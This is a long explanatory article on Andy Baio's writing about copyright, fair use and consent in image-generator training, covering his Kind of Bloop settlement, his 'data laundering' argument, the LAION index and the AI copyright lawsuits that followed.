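# Andy Baio on consent, copyright and fair use in generative AI training

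## What happened with Kind of Bloop, and what did Baio conclude about fair use?

Andy Baio is an American writer and technologist who runs the blog Waxy.org. He founded the events calendar Upcoming, which Yahoo bought in 2005, served as chief technology officer of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and co-founded XOXO, a festival in Portland, Oregon, for independent artists and programmers. Starting in August 2022, he wrote widely cited posts about image generators, programs that make pictures from a written description, and about the artists whose work was used to train them. Twelve years earlier, he had paid a photographer $32,500 over an album cover that he believed was legal.

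### Fair use and image generators

US copyright law gives the maker of a work control over copies of it and over adaptations, which the statute calls derivative works. Fair use is an exception to that control. It makes some unlicensed uses lawful, and courts decide which ones case by case, weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original (published and factual works get less protection than unpublished and creative ones)
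- how much of the original the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value

There is no formula for combining these factors. Much of the argument is about purpose, because under that factor judges ask whether a use is transformative, that is, whether it gives the original a new purpose, meaning or expression. But adaptations also transform the original, and a studio still needs a license to film a novel even though the film changes it enormously.

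Copyright matters for image generators because developers train them on captioned pictures, usually gathered by scraping, which means collecting material from websites automatically and mostly without asking permission. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator that prompted most of Baio's writing on the subject, was trained on datasets of image links and captions that a German nonprofit called LAION compiled. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model (in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers) uses the caption to help predict what that noise was. The software then adjusts the numbers so that the next prediction is slightly better. After many pictures, the numbers encode how words relate to shapes, colors and styles. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the user's description to guide each step.

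A developer has to copy every picture to train a model on it, and in 2022 Baio took up the legal question of whether fair use covers that copying. The finished model does not store the pictures as files, though it can closely reproduce some of them, mostly ones that appeared many times in the training data.

### The album and the demand letter

In April 2009, two weeks after Kickstarter opened, Baio used the site to fund *Kind of Bloop*, a version of Miles Davis's 1959 album *Kind of Blue* in chiptune, music that sounds like 1980s game consoles. Very OK Vinyl's shop page for a later reissue lists 419 backers and a release date of August 17, 2009, the 50th anniversary of the original. Five musicians each recorded one track. Baio writes in *Kind of Screwed* (2011) that he licensed all the songs from Davis's publisher and gave the fundraiser's profits to the musicians.

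For the cover, Baio wanted a pixel art version of Jay Maisel's photograph of Davis from the original sleeve. He tried to draw it himself, failed several times, and asked a friend to do it. He did not get a license from Maisel.

Baio paid for the songs but not the photograph, and his friend Fred Benenson gave a legal reason in Rhizome's *Comment*. US law obliges the owner of a published song to license it, at a set rate, to anyone who wants to record a new version, whereas photographers can refuse. Baio told Benenson that he would have bought a license of that kind for the photo "in a heartbeat", but that "requiring someone's permission to create art that doesn't affect the market" for the original didn't seem right to him. The legal difference explains his choice only in part. Maisel said through his lawyer that he would have refused, but that was after the dispute had begun, so Baio can't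 have relied on it in 2009.

The photographer Doug Menuez gave a less flattering account in *A Copyright Manifesto* (2011). He wrote that Baio posted the cover image in May 2009 and later telephoned Maisel's studio to ask about the photograph. By his account, the studio manager did not know that Baio had already used it, and Baio was vague when asked what he wanted it for. Menuez gave no source for this. If true, it casts doubt on Baio's statement that he never thought the cover would be an issue.

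Maisel's attorneys wrote to Baio in February 2010. They wanted either statutory damages (which a court can award without proof of loss) of up to $150,000 per infringement plus legal fees, or Maisel's actual losses and all profits from the picture. They also wanted $25,000 for violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The complaint covered the pixel art and a thank-you video in which Baio had shown the original sleeve. A reader's comment on Photo Editor's *Jay Maisel defends his copyright and is attacked for it online* (2011) reproduces Baio's account from elsewhere, in which he took the artwork offline, apologized and explained that only 300 albums existed. The lawyers offered to settle for $75,000 and repeated that they would file suit within ten days, and Baio hired a lawyer.

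Seven months of negotiation reduced the figure to $32,500, which Baio paid in September 2010. He also agreed never to use the artwork again. Gizmodo reported that his legal fees added $10,000 to $15,000, and that Maisel's lawyers worked for a share of whatever they recovered. Baio insisted on one concession, the right to discuss the case in public.

No judge ever ruled on the cover, and Maisel almost certainly never sued. Several accounts say he did, including A Photo Editor and PetaPixel's *Copyright Infringement and the Culture of Suing Artists Into Submission* (2013). But in a post that lawyers for both men reviewed before he published it, Baio wrote that he was "threatened with a lawsuit" and settled out of court. Terry Hart, a copyright lawyer with no sympathy for Baio's position, also wrote at Copyhype (2011) that the two settled without litigation.

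### Was the cover fair use?

Baio based most of his fair use argument on transformation. He wrote that the album was an experiment in whether the cold, mechanical tones of game music could convey the warmth of *Kind of Blue*, and that the cover was a similar experiment in whether pixel art could capture the essence of the photograph with a fraction of its resolution and color. He cited a 2006 ruling in favor of the artist Jeff Koons, who had used a fashion photograph in a painting.

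Hart replied that all of this describes new expression, which isn't enough for fair use. Nearly every adaptation has some, and the statute reserves adaptations to the copyright owner. Drawing on a survey of fair use cases by the law professor Neil Netanel, Hart argued that courts mostly look for a different purpose. Koons won in 2006 because he used the photograph as raw material for a comment on mass media, and the court remarked that he would have been "ill advised" to rely on the change of medium alone. He had lost a case in 1992 over a sculpture copied from a photograph. On Hart's reading, Baio used cover art as cover art. He translated it into 8-bit just as the album translated the songs, and he knew that the songs needed licenses.

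This is the best argument against Baio, and he only partly answers it in his post. He said that the illustration "comments on" the photograph, and courts protect commentary on the original, most famously in parody. But he also said he aimed to capture the original's artistic essence, which sounds more like homage.

The law on this point has also changed twice since then. A Photo Editor, siding with Maisel, relied on a 2011 ruling against the artist Richard Prince to argue that a transformative use must comment on the original. In 2013 an appeals court reversed most of that ruling and rejected the requirement. Then in 2023 the Supreme Court held that the purpose factor went against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's silkscreen of the musician Prince to a magazine. The silkscreen was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the Court reasoned that both pictures served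 substantially the same purpose, as portraits of Prince to illustrate magazine stories about him. Baio's case looks a lot like that, because his album cover was made from another album cover. He might well have won on the purpose factor in 2013, but he would probably lose on it today.

Baio's case on the other factors was mixed. He called the photograph creative but "primarily documentary" and noted that it was already published. A Photo Editor replied that creative photographs have had full protection for over a century, even when they show real people. That is correct, so this factor, the nature of the original work, leans towards Maisel.

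On the amount taken, Baio argued that the low resolution left few of the photograph's protectable elements, and that courts "routinely" find fair use even where someone takes a whole image. Hart's arguments were stronger on both points. Copyright in a photograph protects the pose, arrangement, angle, lighting and shading, and most of those survive in the pixel version. Hart disputed "routinely" by citing Barton Beebe's study of fair use opinions from 1978 to 2005, in which courts found fair use in 27.3% of the 99 opinions where the defendant had taken the entire work.

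Baio's strongest argument was about the market, since nobody shopping for a Maisel print would buy a chiptune album instead. A Photo Editor objected that the law also counts the potential market for adaptations, including ones the owner has no plans to make, since owners can change their minds. That's correct as law, but it's hard to find income that Maisel lost, because his lawyer wrote that he was "a purist when it comes to his photography" and would never have licensed pixel art. The lawyer also wrote that Maisel "felt violated" to find the picture altered and spread across websites. Maisel's complaint was about control over his picture. No fair use factor covers that, although the exclusive right to authorize adaptations, which fair use limits, includes the right to refuse.

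Max C., who had no stake in the dispute, also went through the fair use factors in *Fair Use of the Week*, a post on a Yale law and technology blog. Max C. thought the nature of the work and the amount taken favored Maisel, while the market effect favored Baio. On transformation, Max C. narrowly sided with Baio because the picture gained a new meaning as the cover of an 8-bit album, but was uneasy about any rule that would let people appropriate a photograph just by lowering its resolution. Commenters pointed out that the artist had drawn the cover by hand, pixel by pixel. Since even a sympathetic reader thought the transformation question was close, Baio was overconfident in saying there wasn't "any question" about it.

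### The lesson Baio drew, and the reply

Baio concluded that the four fair use factors hardly matter in practice. Anyone can sue, and defending a suit is expensive however good the defense is, so fair use protects people who can afford to argue it in court. He wrote that he settled because it was "the least expensive option available", and he insisted that paying was no admission of guilt. He advised other artists to seek permission for anything commercial or potentially objectionable, or else be ready for court. He also described feeling "irrationally skittish" about publishing almost anything afterwards.

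The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had offered to defend Baio for free, but he would still have borne the risk of losing. US law caps statutory damages for one work at $30,000 in an ordinary case and $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and a court can also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. If Baio had put his chance of winning at two in three, a one-in-three chance of losing $150,000 would have meant an expected loss of $50,000, not counting fees or years of worry. That uses the worst-case award, so it overstates the danger, but it shows how someone with a good case and a free lawyer could still sensibly pay $32,500 to settle.

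In early 2013 Baio widened the argument in "The New Prohibition", a talk for the CreativeMornings lecture series in Portland. In a passage that AIGA Portland quoted, he said that all art builds on earlier work and that the lone inventor is a myth. The organizers' abstract lists cover songs on YouTube, fan fiction, mashups and supercuts (rapid montages of clips) as violations of copyright. Baio had once found it funny that young people wrote "no copyright intended" under their videos, but by 2013, according to Techdirt's *Andy Baio On The New Prohibition Created By Copyright*, he was afraid for them. He proposed making non-commercial use non-infringing. It's not obvious that this would have protected his own album cover, since he sold the album.

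Patricia Aufderheide, an American University professor who has written a book on reclaiming fair use, thought Baio's talk would do real harm. In *Why Andy Baio’s ‘Kind of Bloop’ Copyright Case Shouldn’t Dissuade Fair Use*, Aufderheide (2013) called his experience horrendous but atypical. He had told his audience that "fair use is not a law", though it is section 107 of the Copyright Act. His own video relied on fair use to include clips, yet he also said that "nothing you have ever made is fair use". People rely on fair use constantly, in news reports and student papers, and almost nobody sues them. She thought self-censorship was the worse threat to creativity, and that fair use gets stronger when people practice it. For remixers unsure whether their work qualifies, she recommended the codes of practice that various creative communities have written.

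She was right about the slogans and that one bad case is little evidence of the average remixer's risk. But her evidence about how often such disputes happen is weaker than it looks. She called lawsuits extremely rare, but a count of lawsuits would leave out Baio's dispute, since nobody sued. Settlements like his are usually confidential, so no one knows how many there are. She also called threatening letters extraordinarily rare, but gave no figure. Two of the victories she cited went to defendants who could pay for a defense, Georgia State University and the producers of the musical *Jersey Boys*. Techdirt's *Fair Use Protects Some Uses, But It Is Still Way Too Weak* agreed with Baio on the main point, that statutory damages bear no relation to the harm in cases like his and that a determined lawyer can make the four factors favor either side.

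Aufderheide agreed that the damages were far too high. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to tell an artist who faces a small chance of a ruinous bill. Her advice is better suited to someone who can absorb the loss.

*Kind of Bloop* came out on vinyl in 2024, for its 15th anniversary. In his announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *15th anniversary vinyl edition of a kind of bloop* (2024), Baio said that the label, Mana Wave, had taken on all the licensing and commissioned new cover art from a pixel artist named Tofu. The songs were released under mechanical licenses, the same kind of permission Baio had wanted for the photograph.

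## Does Baio think training on scraped work is fair use?

In 2022 Baio left the question open. He published his first long post about image generators, *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, that August, within days of Stable Diffusion's release. He wrote that training on copyrighted material "may be fair use, but only a judge can decide that", and he expected the matter to end up in court. He noticed that OpenAI had removed celebrity faces and Disney and Marvel characters from the training data of its image generator, DALL·E 2. This suggested to him that the company knew which owners were most likely to sue.

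Baio had been much surer in earlier disputes. He thought his album cover was plainly fair use, and in April 2020 he made a similar argument for some AI-generated audio. The anonymous creator of a YouTube channel called Vocal Synthesis had made Jay-Z appear to recite *Hamlet*. The creator used a neural network that, as the Daily Dot explained, learns a voice from many samples. Jay-Z's company, Roc Nation, got YouTube to remove two of the videos. Techdirt's *Jay-Z Claims Copyright On Audio Deepfake Of Him Reciting Hamlet* quotes Baio's response that there was "a strong case for transformation", because nothing recognizable from the original recordings survived. He added that most of the videos were parodies, that the creator made no money from them, and that they did not harm the market for Jay-Z's records.

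A commercial image generator has few of those advantages. Its owner charges for it, most of the pictures aren't parodies, and Baio expected such tools to reduce demand for stock photography and commissioned illustration. He therefore had good legal reasons to be less confident in 2022. However, he didn't work through all four factors for training, as he had for the album cover.

He treated the ethics as a separate matter. In the August post he asked whether it is ethical to train on copyrighted work without permission or attribution, to let people generate pictures in artists' styles without paying those artists, and to charge for the service. That November, in *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), he spoke to Ogbogu Kalu, a student who had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one illustrator's pictures. Baio said that if this is fair use, the artist's opinion doesn't matter legally, and asked whether the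 artist should have any say anyway.

### Is a model like an artist finding inspiration?

Baio rejects the comparison, often made by people who defend training, between a model learning from pictures and an art student doing the same. In the August post he called it "completely absurd". He wrote that models memorize features from hundreds of millions of images and can produce thousands of new ones every minute, which no human could do. In November the technology commentator Chris Pirillo asked him on Mastodon whether artists also absorb each other's styles. Baio replied that models "can't be inspired at all", any more than Google's algorithm is inspired to serve relevant search results. He added that these systems generate millions of images a day, typically as a commercial service, and that the comparison seemed misguided in "legal/ethical debates".

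The best case for the comparison rests on what copyright protects, not on whether the model feels anything. Copyright covers particular pictures, but leaves style and technique free for anyone to use. A painter can study a thousand of someone's landscapes, learn how she handles light, and sell competing landscapes without owing her anything. If a model picks up the same kind of general knowledge, and its output doesn't copy any particular picture, then the artist has lost nothing that copyright gave her. None of the four fair use factors depends on whether anyone was inspired, so Baio's reply to Pirillo doesn't fully answer this version of the argument.

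But the comparison with human learning leaves out that a developer has to download copies of the pictures, which a painter can learn from just by looking. A person who saved several hundred million pictures to a hard drive to study them would also need a legal defense. The US Copyright Office made a similar point in its 2025 report on AI training, arguing that an educational purpose wouldn't make it fair use for a student to copy every book in the library.

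In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the comparison between training a model and teaching a person. Each was hearing a suit by authors whose books a company had used to train language models. The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* argued that training would lead to "an explosion of works" competing with theirs, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* recounts. Judge William Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that analogy, reasoning that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

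Chhabria's reasoning is close to Baio's point about scale, and it bears directly on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. The point about commercial services also matters legally, because the first factor considers whether a use is commercial. The claim that models can't be inspired works better as an ethical argument than a legal one. People might gladly let a student learn from their pictures because the student is a person trying to make a living, but feel they owe no such favor to a company's software. Baio doesn't spell this out, and he doesn't conclude from any of these objections that training is illegal.

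### How data laundering works

Baio made his most specific legal argument in "AI Data Laundering", published at the end of September 2022. Meta had just announced Make-A-Video, which generates short clips from written descriptions. Its training data included 10.7 million video clips that researchers at Oxford University had scraped from the stock agency Shutterstock. The researchers had relied on a British copyright exception for noncommercial research. Meta is a commercial company, and Baio presumed it would eventually use the technology in its products.

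He saw this as an example of a wider practice, which goes roughly like this:

1. A university or nonprofit collects the data, and sometimes trains the model as well.
2. A company pays for that work, or adopts the result once it is public.
3. If anyone sues over the collecting or training, the university or nonprofit can point to its noncommercial purpose, which counts in its favor under the first fair use factor.
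4. The company sells a product built on the result, and leaves the researchers to answer questions about copyright and privacy.

Baio wrote that leaving data collection and model training to noncommercial groups lets corporations "avoid accountability and potential legal liability", in a passage featured in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. He repeated that nobody yet knew whether training infringes copyright, but said infringement would be "a harder case to make" if the work was done in a noncommercial setting.

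Stable Diffusion was his main example. Many people thought that Stability AI had created it, but a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich developed the model, using computing power that Stability donated. The training images came through the nonprofit LAION, and Stability paid for LAION's computing too. In an interview that Baio had quoted in August, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that he had largely funded both organizations with money from his hedge fund career. Baio worried that a court might excuse the university and the nonprofit while Stability kept selling access to the model through DreamStudio, its paid service.

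There is decent evidence that companies commonly get their data this way. According to notes from a talk, published on The Laboratorium, the researcher Kyle Lo estimated that 80 to 100% of the data for language models comes from web scrapers such as Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. But Lo pointed out that these nonprofits were operating long before generative AI, so nobody can have set them up to protect today's AI companies. Baio's case is stronger for LAION, because the company that benefited from it also helped fund it.

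"Laundering" is also a slightly misleading word. Laundering money means hiding where it came from, but LAION published its datasets for anyone to inspect. Baio had praised the team behind Stable Diffusion as "very transparent" about training, in contrast to OpenAI, which kept its data secret. His complaint was about responsibility, because an artist could find out exactly what had happened and still have trouble working out whom to blame.

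### Would a nonprofit origin protect the company?

A company that does any training itself probably can't rely on another party's fair use defense. Fair use excuses a particular use, so a second party that copies the same pictures for its own purpose needs its own defense. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) describes generative AI as a supply chain with eight stages, from the making of the original works through dataset collection and training to the generation of new output. A different party can be responsible for the copying at each stage.

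Meta's case is fairly easy to decide on this view. Meta had to copy the Shutterstock clips to train Make-A-Video, and the Oxford researchers' exception did not cover that copying. Meta could argue that its own work was still research at that point, but it would then be relying on its own purpose, not Oxford's. The same goes for anyone who trains on LAION's data, because LAION distributes links and captions, and each developer has to download the pictures again.

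*Bartz* supports this reading. One of the collections Anthropic downloaded was Books3, which an independent programmer had compiled from pirated books and shared online. Alsup treated it like the company's other pirated copies, so Anthropic still had to answer for its own download even though it hadn't compiled the collection.

The arrangement has a better chance of working when a company receives a finished model, as Stability arguably did with the first version of Stable Diffusion. If the Munich group did all the training, Stability may not have copied any pictures in the process. An artist could still sue, but would have to argue either that the model itself contains copies of the training pictures, so that Stability makes and distributes copies whenever it hands the model over, or that Stability shares responsibility for the researchers' copying because it helped pay for it. The second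 argument fails if the researchers' copying was fair use, because there would be no infringement for Stability to share responsibility for. Baio was worried about this gap. A judge might close it by deciding that research a company pays for, and then sells, was never really noncommercial. Stability trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 itself and released it that November, so the gap is much less useful to it for later models.

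German courts have already considered the nonprofit half of the arrangement. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, LAION downloaded it to analyze the picture and match it with a text description. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024, and a higher court rejected Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025. Kneschke has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, where Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists it as pending.

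German law has no general fair use rule, but it has specific exceptions for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections. The appeal judges found that LAION qualified for the research exception because it is a noncommercial association that does AI research, which seems to support Baio's theory. But Freshfields reports that they also found it qualified for the general exception, which companies can use too. That exception doesn't apply if the owner has reserved mining rights through a machine-readable notice, and the judges held that the stock agency's written terms didn't meet that standard. So on the appeal court's reasoning, LAION would have won even as a business.

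German law also has a safeguard against the kind of arrangement Baio described. An organization loses the research exception if a private company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its findings. The first Hamburg court found that Kneschke hadn't shown this of LAION, which gave its dataset away to everyone. Free publication therefore helps the nonprofit keep its protection, even when a company that funded it is one of the main beneficiaries. The courts didn't have to decide whether that company could lawfully train on the dataset. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) notes that the case was about copying an image to create a dataset, not training a model.

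### What have US judges and officials decided since?

Baio doesn't seem to have published any comment on the lawsuits. In *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, Dorrell counts more than 50 US copyright cases against technology companies over scraped material.

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* come closest so far to answering Baio's question, although both are about books and language models. Alsup held that training Claude, Anthropic's language model, was fair use, and that so was scanning printed books the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books, which it said was to build a central library, and Alsup didn't accept that as a transformative purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future*. The company then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic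 fairness hearing* lists the final approval hearing for May 14, 2026.

Chhabria also ruled for the company, Meta, but much more reluctantly. He thought a flood of AI-generated books could harm the market for human-written ones, even if none of them copied anything, and that this harm could defeat a fair use defense. Meta won because the authors who sued hadn't produced evidence of such harm. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* describes his opinion as a roadmap for other authors making the same argument. It could also help illustrators, if they can show that they are losing commissions to image generators.

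Both defendants were commercial companies, and both won on training without having a university or nonprofit do the copying for them. This makes Baio's argument about the first factor look less important than it did in 2022. The Supreme Court has said since 1994 that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial purpose matters, and both judges found training highly transformative. If other courts agree, AI companies don't need the protection Baio accused them of arranging, but if other courts disagree, who did the copying could matter a great deal.

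In 2023, while preparing its report, the Copyright Office asked the public about Baio's scenario. It wanted to know how fair use should apply when someone adapts a noncommercial dataset or model for commercial use, and whether it matters that a for-profit developer funded the research. In the version of the report it released in May 2025, the Office thought noncommercial research would probably be fair use if the model couldn't reproduce parts of the works. It thought commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing content went beyond fair use, especially if the developer got them illegally. On that approach, a company selling an image generator couldn't strengthen its fair use defense much by pointing out that a nonprofit had gathered the pictures.

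The report doesn't bind judges, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had once offered to defend Baio for free, urged them to ignore it. In *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs*, which appeared on Techdirt, the group argued that the Office had confused training a model with what people later do with it. It also called the market argument speculative, since a fan of the *Bridgerton* novels won't accept just any romance as a substitute. That's a fair point about famous novelists, but it's less convincing for stock photography, where a buyer often just needs a usable picture of a common subject, such as a handshake.

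The two sides are still making these arguments in court. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) supports the developers of the Mosaic language models in a California suit. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, backs the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York. It argues that training has no transformative purpose, that AI companies can already buy licenses, and that the 2023 Warhol ruling undermines the older cases OpenAI relies on.

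In the case most relevant to Baio's question, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October but let them amend their complaint. He wanted them to explain how Stable Diffusion could contain compressed copies of their pictures and, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, what each company had done. The amended complaint added seven artists and another defendant, Runway, and in August 2024 Orrick allowed all their copyright claims to proceed. Butterick, one of their lawyers, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that this didn't mean they had won, only that "we get to start".

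Orrick did not decide whether the model contains the artists' work in some form. The answer also determines how much protection Stability gets from having received a finished model. Stability is arguing fair use in a different suit, over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that Stability asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss the claims, partly on the ground of fair use.

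On September 28, 2026, Orrick postponed the summary judgment hearing in the artists' lawsuit, *Andersen*, for the second time that year. At the hearing, he could rule on fair use without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), it is now scheduled for September 29, 2027, five years after Baio's post on data laundering, and Orrick doesn't expect to allow any more delays.

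## What does Baio say artists are owed, and can an opt-out provide it?

In his 2022 posts, Baio complained that artists couldn't find out which pictures a company had trained on, had no chance to refuse, and got no credit. His most concrete request, near the end of the August post, was for the few companies that could afford to build image generators to offer, "at the very least", an opt-out from future training. He also wanted them to find new ways to help artists who choose to take part.

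He addressed all this to the companies in mild terms ("It would be nice if..."). He didn't call for a new law or a mandatory license, and the legal change he proposed in his 2013 talk would have weakened copyright. A mandatory license wouldn't have resolved his complaint about consent, because artists would be paid but couldn't refuse. He raised the question of compensation but didn't suggest an amount or say who should pay.

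### Finding out what was in the training data

LAION published its datasets, but the files were too large and obscure for most artists to search. In late August 2022, about a week after Stable Diffusion's release, Baio and the programmer Simon Willison put part of the data on a website where anyone could search the captions. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison (2022) explains how he built the site with Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing databases. The site had 12,096,835 entries and initially cost $1.87 a month to host.

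The index covered about 0.5% of the 2.3 billion pictures in the model's first round of training, and about 2% of the 600 million used to train its last three versions. LAION had used software to predict how attractive people would find each picture, and the index wasn't a random sample because Baio and Willison included only pictures that scored 6 or more. Nearly half of the indexed pictures came from 100 web domains.

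| Source | Pictures in the index | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | over 1 million | 8.5% |
| WordPress-hosted blogs | 819,000 | 6.8% |
| Fine Art America (prints and posters) | 698,000 | 5.8% |
| 123RF (stock images) | 497,000 | 4.1% |
| Shopify stores | 244,000 | 2.0% |
| Flickr | 121,000 | 1.0% |
| DeviantArt | 67,000 | 0.6% |

Baio warned that the domain doesn't always show where a picture originated, since people repost each other's work. Only 6,292 pictures came from the portfolio site ArtStation, but another 2,740 with "artstation" in the caption came from other sites, such as Pinterest.

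He also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists' names. Thomas Kinkade's name matched the most pictures, 9,268, and only three of the top 25 artists were still alive. Greg Rutkowski, a living fantasy artist whose name people often put in their prompts, appeared in just 15 captions.

That number is surprisingly low, since at the same rate Rutkowski's name would appear in the captions of only about 750 of the full 600 million pictures. Some of his work probably had captions that didn't mention him. The model may also have learned to associate some names with styles through its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the model can use. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used an encoder that OpenAI had trained on a dataset it never released, so nobody outside OpenAI could search that data. An artist who found nothing in the index therefore couldn't conclude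 much about whether the model had learned their style.

The index still gave journalists something specific to report. Willison noted that stories mentioning the analysis reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* websites on the same day. In a notice dated December 20, 2023, he said the search tool was no longer available. He gave no reason, but on that day Stanford researchers reported that LAION's largest dataset included links to child sexual abuse images, and LAION took the dataset offline.

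Baio and Willison could build the index only because LAION was open about its data. Openness also gives critics and plaintiffs evidence, so companies have a good reason not to disclose their training data voluntarily. Disclosure may need a law more than anything else Baio wanted for artists.

### Consent, and Baio's own photographs

Baio's own photographs had ended up in a training dataset. He had put them on Flickr under a Creative Commons license, a standard permission for anyone to reuse a work on stated conditions. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, helped produce a research collection of about 99 million such photos. The next year, researchers at the University of Washington used it to create MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition software. Baio gave its size as 3.5 million photographs of more than 670,000 people. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, counted 3,311,471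 photographs from 48,383 Flickr accounts.

Harvey also checked the licenses. All of them required credit, which the dataset didn't give, and 69% prohibited commercial use. Thousands of organizations downloaded MegaFace, including the defense contractor Northrop Grumman and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. SenseTime, a Chinese company whose technology has been used to monitor Uighurs, also used it. Its chief marketing officer told the *New York Times*, in *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019), that its researchers used the dataset only for academic purposes.

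Harvey calculated that each commercial use of the dataset would amount to 3,311,471 license violations. That assumes the users needed a license. Creative Commons conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission, so if fair use covers the copying, a photographer can't enforce the requirement to give credit or the ban on commercial use. Baio had stated his terms in advance, as Flickr encouraged, but they didn't change what the researchers did.

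Baio thought the researchers had avoided an opt-in because asking for permission slows technological progress. Asking would certainly have slowed them, but messaging 48,383 account holders was feasible, unlike contacting everyone behind LAION's billions of links. More likely, they avoided it because most people wouldn't have replied and they wanted a very large dataset. Even a perfect opt-in for photographers would have left out the people in the pictures, who had more to fear from face recognition than the photographers did.

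The University of Washington eventually stopped distributing MegaFace, but other researchers had already made new datasets from it. A Princeton team found in 2021 that several of these were still available and in use. This is a good practical reason to ask for consent before collecting the data.

In November 2022 Baio wrote of tools for fine-tuning image generators that "missing in most of these conversations is any discussion of consent". His own reporting shows that it isn't always clear whose consent a developer would need. The illustrator Hollie Mengert, who would have refused permission for a model of her style, told him that she couldn't have granted it for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney owned them. If an opt-in required the copyright holder's consent, Disney could agree to training that the artist opposes, whereas requiring the artist's consent would give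 her a veto that she doesn't have under copyright law. Baio usually speaks of artists, which suggests he means the artist's consent, but he doesn't discuss the difference.

Attribution can also conflict with consent. Ogbogu Kalu, who made the model, said he had used Mengert's name because he didn't want to obscure her influence, but the use of her name bothered her most. The developer of a general image generator could credit artists by publishing a list of the training pictures. Crediting the right people for each new image is much harder, because training on every picture adjusts the same set of numbers.

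Baio conceded in August that if image generators had required artists' permission, "they likely wouldn't exist". That, and his love of playing with the tools, may be why the minimum he asked for was only an opt-out. His prediction now looks a little too pessimistic, because Adobe has shown that a company can build an image generator without scraping the web for pictures. Its generator, Firefly, was released in 2023 and trained mainly on Adobe's own licensed stock library. But Adobe relied on agreements that contributors had already accepted and didn't ask them to opt in to AI training, so Firefly doesn't show that a company could build a generator if it had to ask each artist.

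### The opt-outs that followed

When Baio wrote the August post, artists had no way to opt out of Stable Diffusion's training data. Soon afterwards Spawning, a group founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, launched Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could search the training data for their work and opt it out. Stability AI said it would honor those requests. HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says* quotes Spawning's announcement that its campaign had led to 78 million opt-outs.

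The 78 million opted-out works are a little over 1% of the 5.85 billion entries in LAION's full collection. We can't infer much from that percentage about how many artists objected, because most pictures on the web aren't by professional artists. The 78 million is also a count of works, not people, and a single platform can opt out a huge number at once.

DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work, showed how much the default matters. In November 2022 it launched its own image generator and told members to opt out if they didn't want outside companies to train on their art. Members were furious, and the site quickly reversed the default, marking every work as opted out with a "noai" tag. The tag is a line of code used to request that AI developers not use a page's images, and it works only if developers respect it. In December 2022 an anonymous commenter on kradeelav's blog wrote that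 LAION did, but this is weak evidence.

Other people were skeptical of opt-outs from the start. AI Snake Oil's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* called them an ineffective way to govern the technology and argued that AI developers were pushing their costs onto others. Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability, told Veltman (2023) that not every company offers an opt-out and that those that do "often don't make the process easy". The illustrator Eva Toorenent said in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* that opting out is laborious for artists and leaves technology companies with all the power. That tool, Nightshade, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong things. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia, thought this might make companies more willing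 to pay royalties. A company that ignores an opt-out risks no such damage to its model.

By 2026 artists had more tools to choose from, but Hingle (2026) reports that hardly anyone uses them. The oldest is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated crawlers to avoid. In a survey of 203 professional artists, 75% wanted to block AI crawlers and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. At least 34% therefore wanted to block the crawlers but didn't know about the main way to ask. The researchers recruited through Discord and professional social media, so the respondents may have been angrier about AI than most artists. They may also have known more about the web, in which case the share of all artists who have never heard of robots.txt could easily be higher than 59%.

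It's hard to call an opt-out consent. A developer can't treat silence as agreement when a third of the artists in a survey object and don't know how to say so. DeviantArt's approach is better because the site opts everyone out by default, and artists who want to take part can change the setting.

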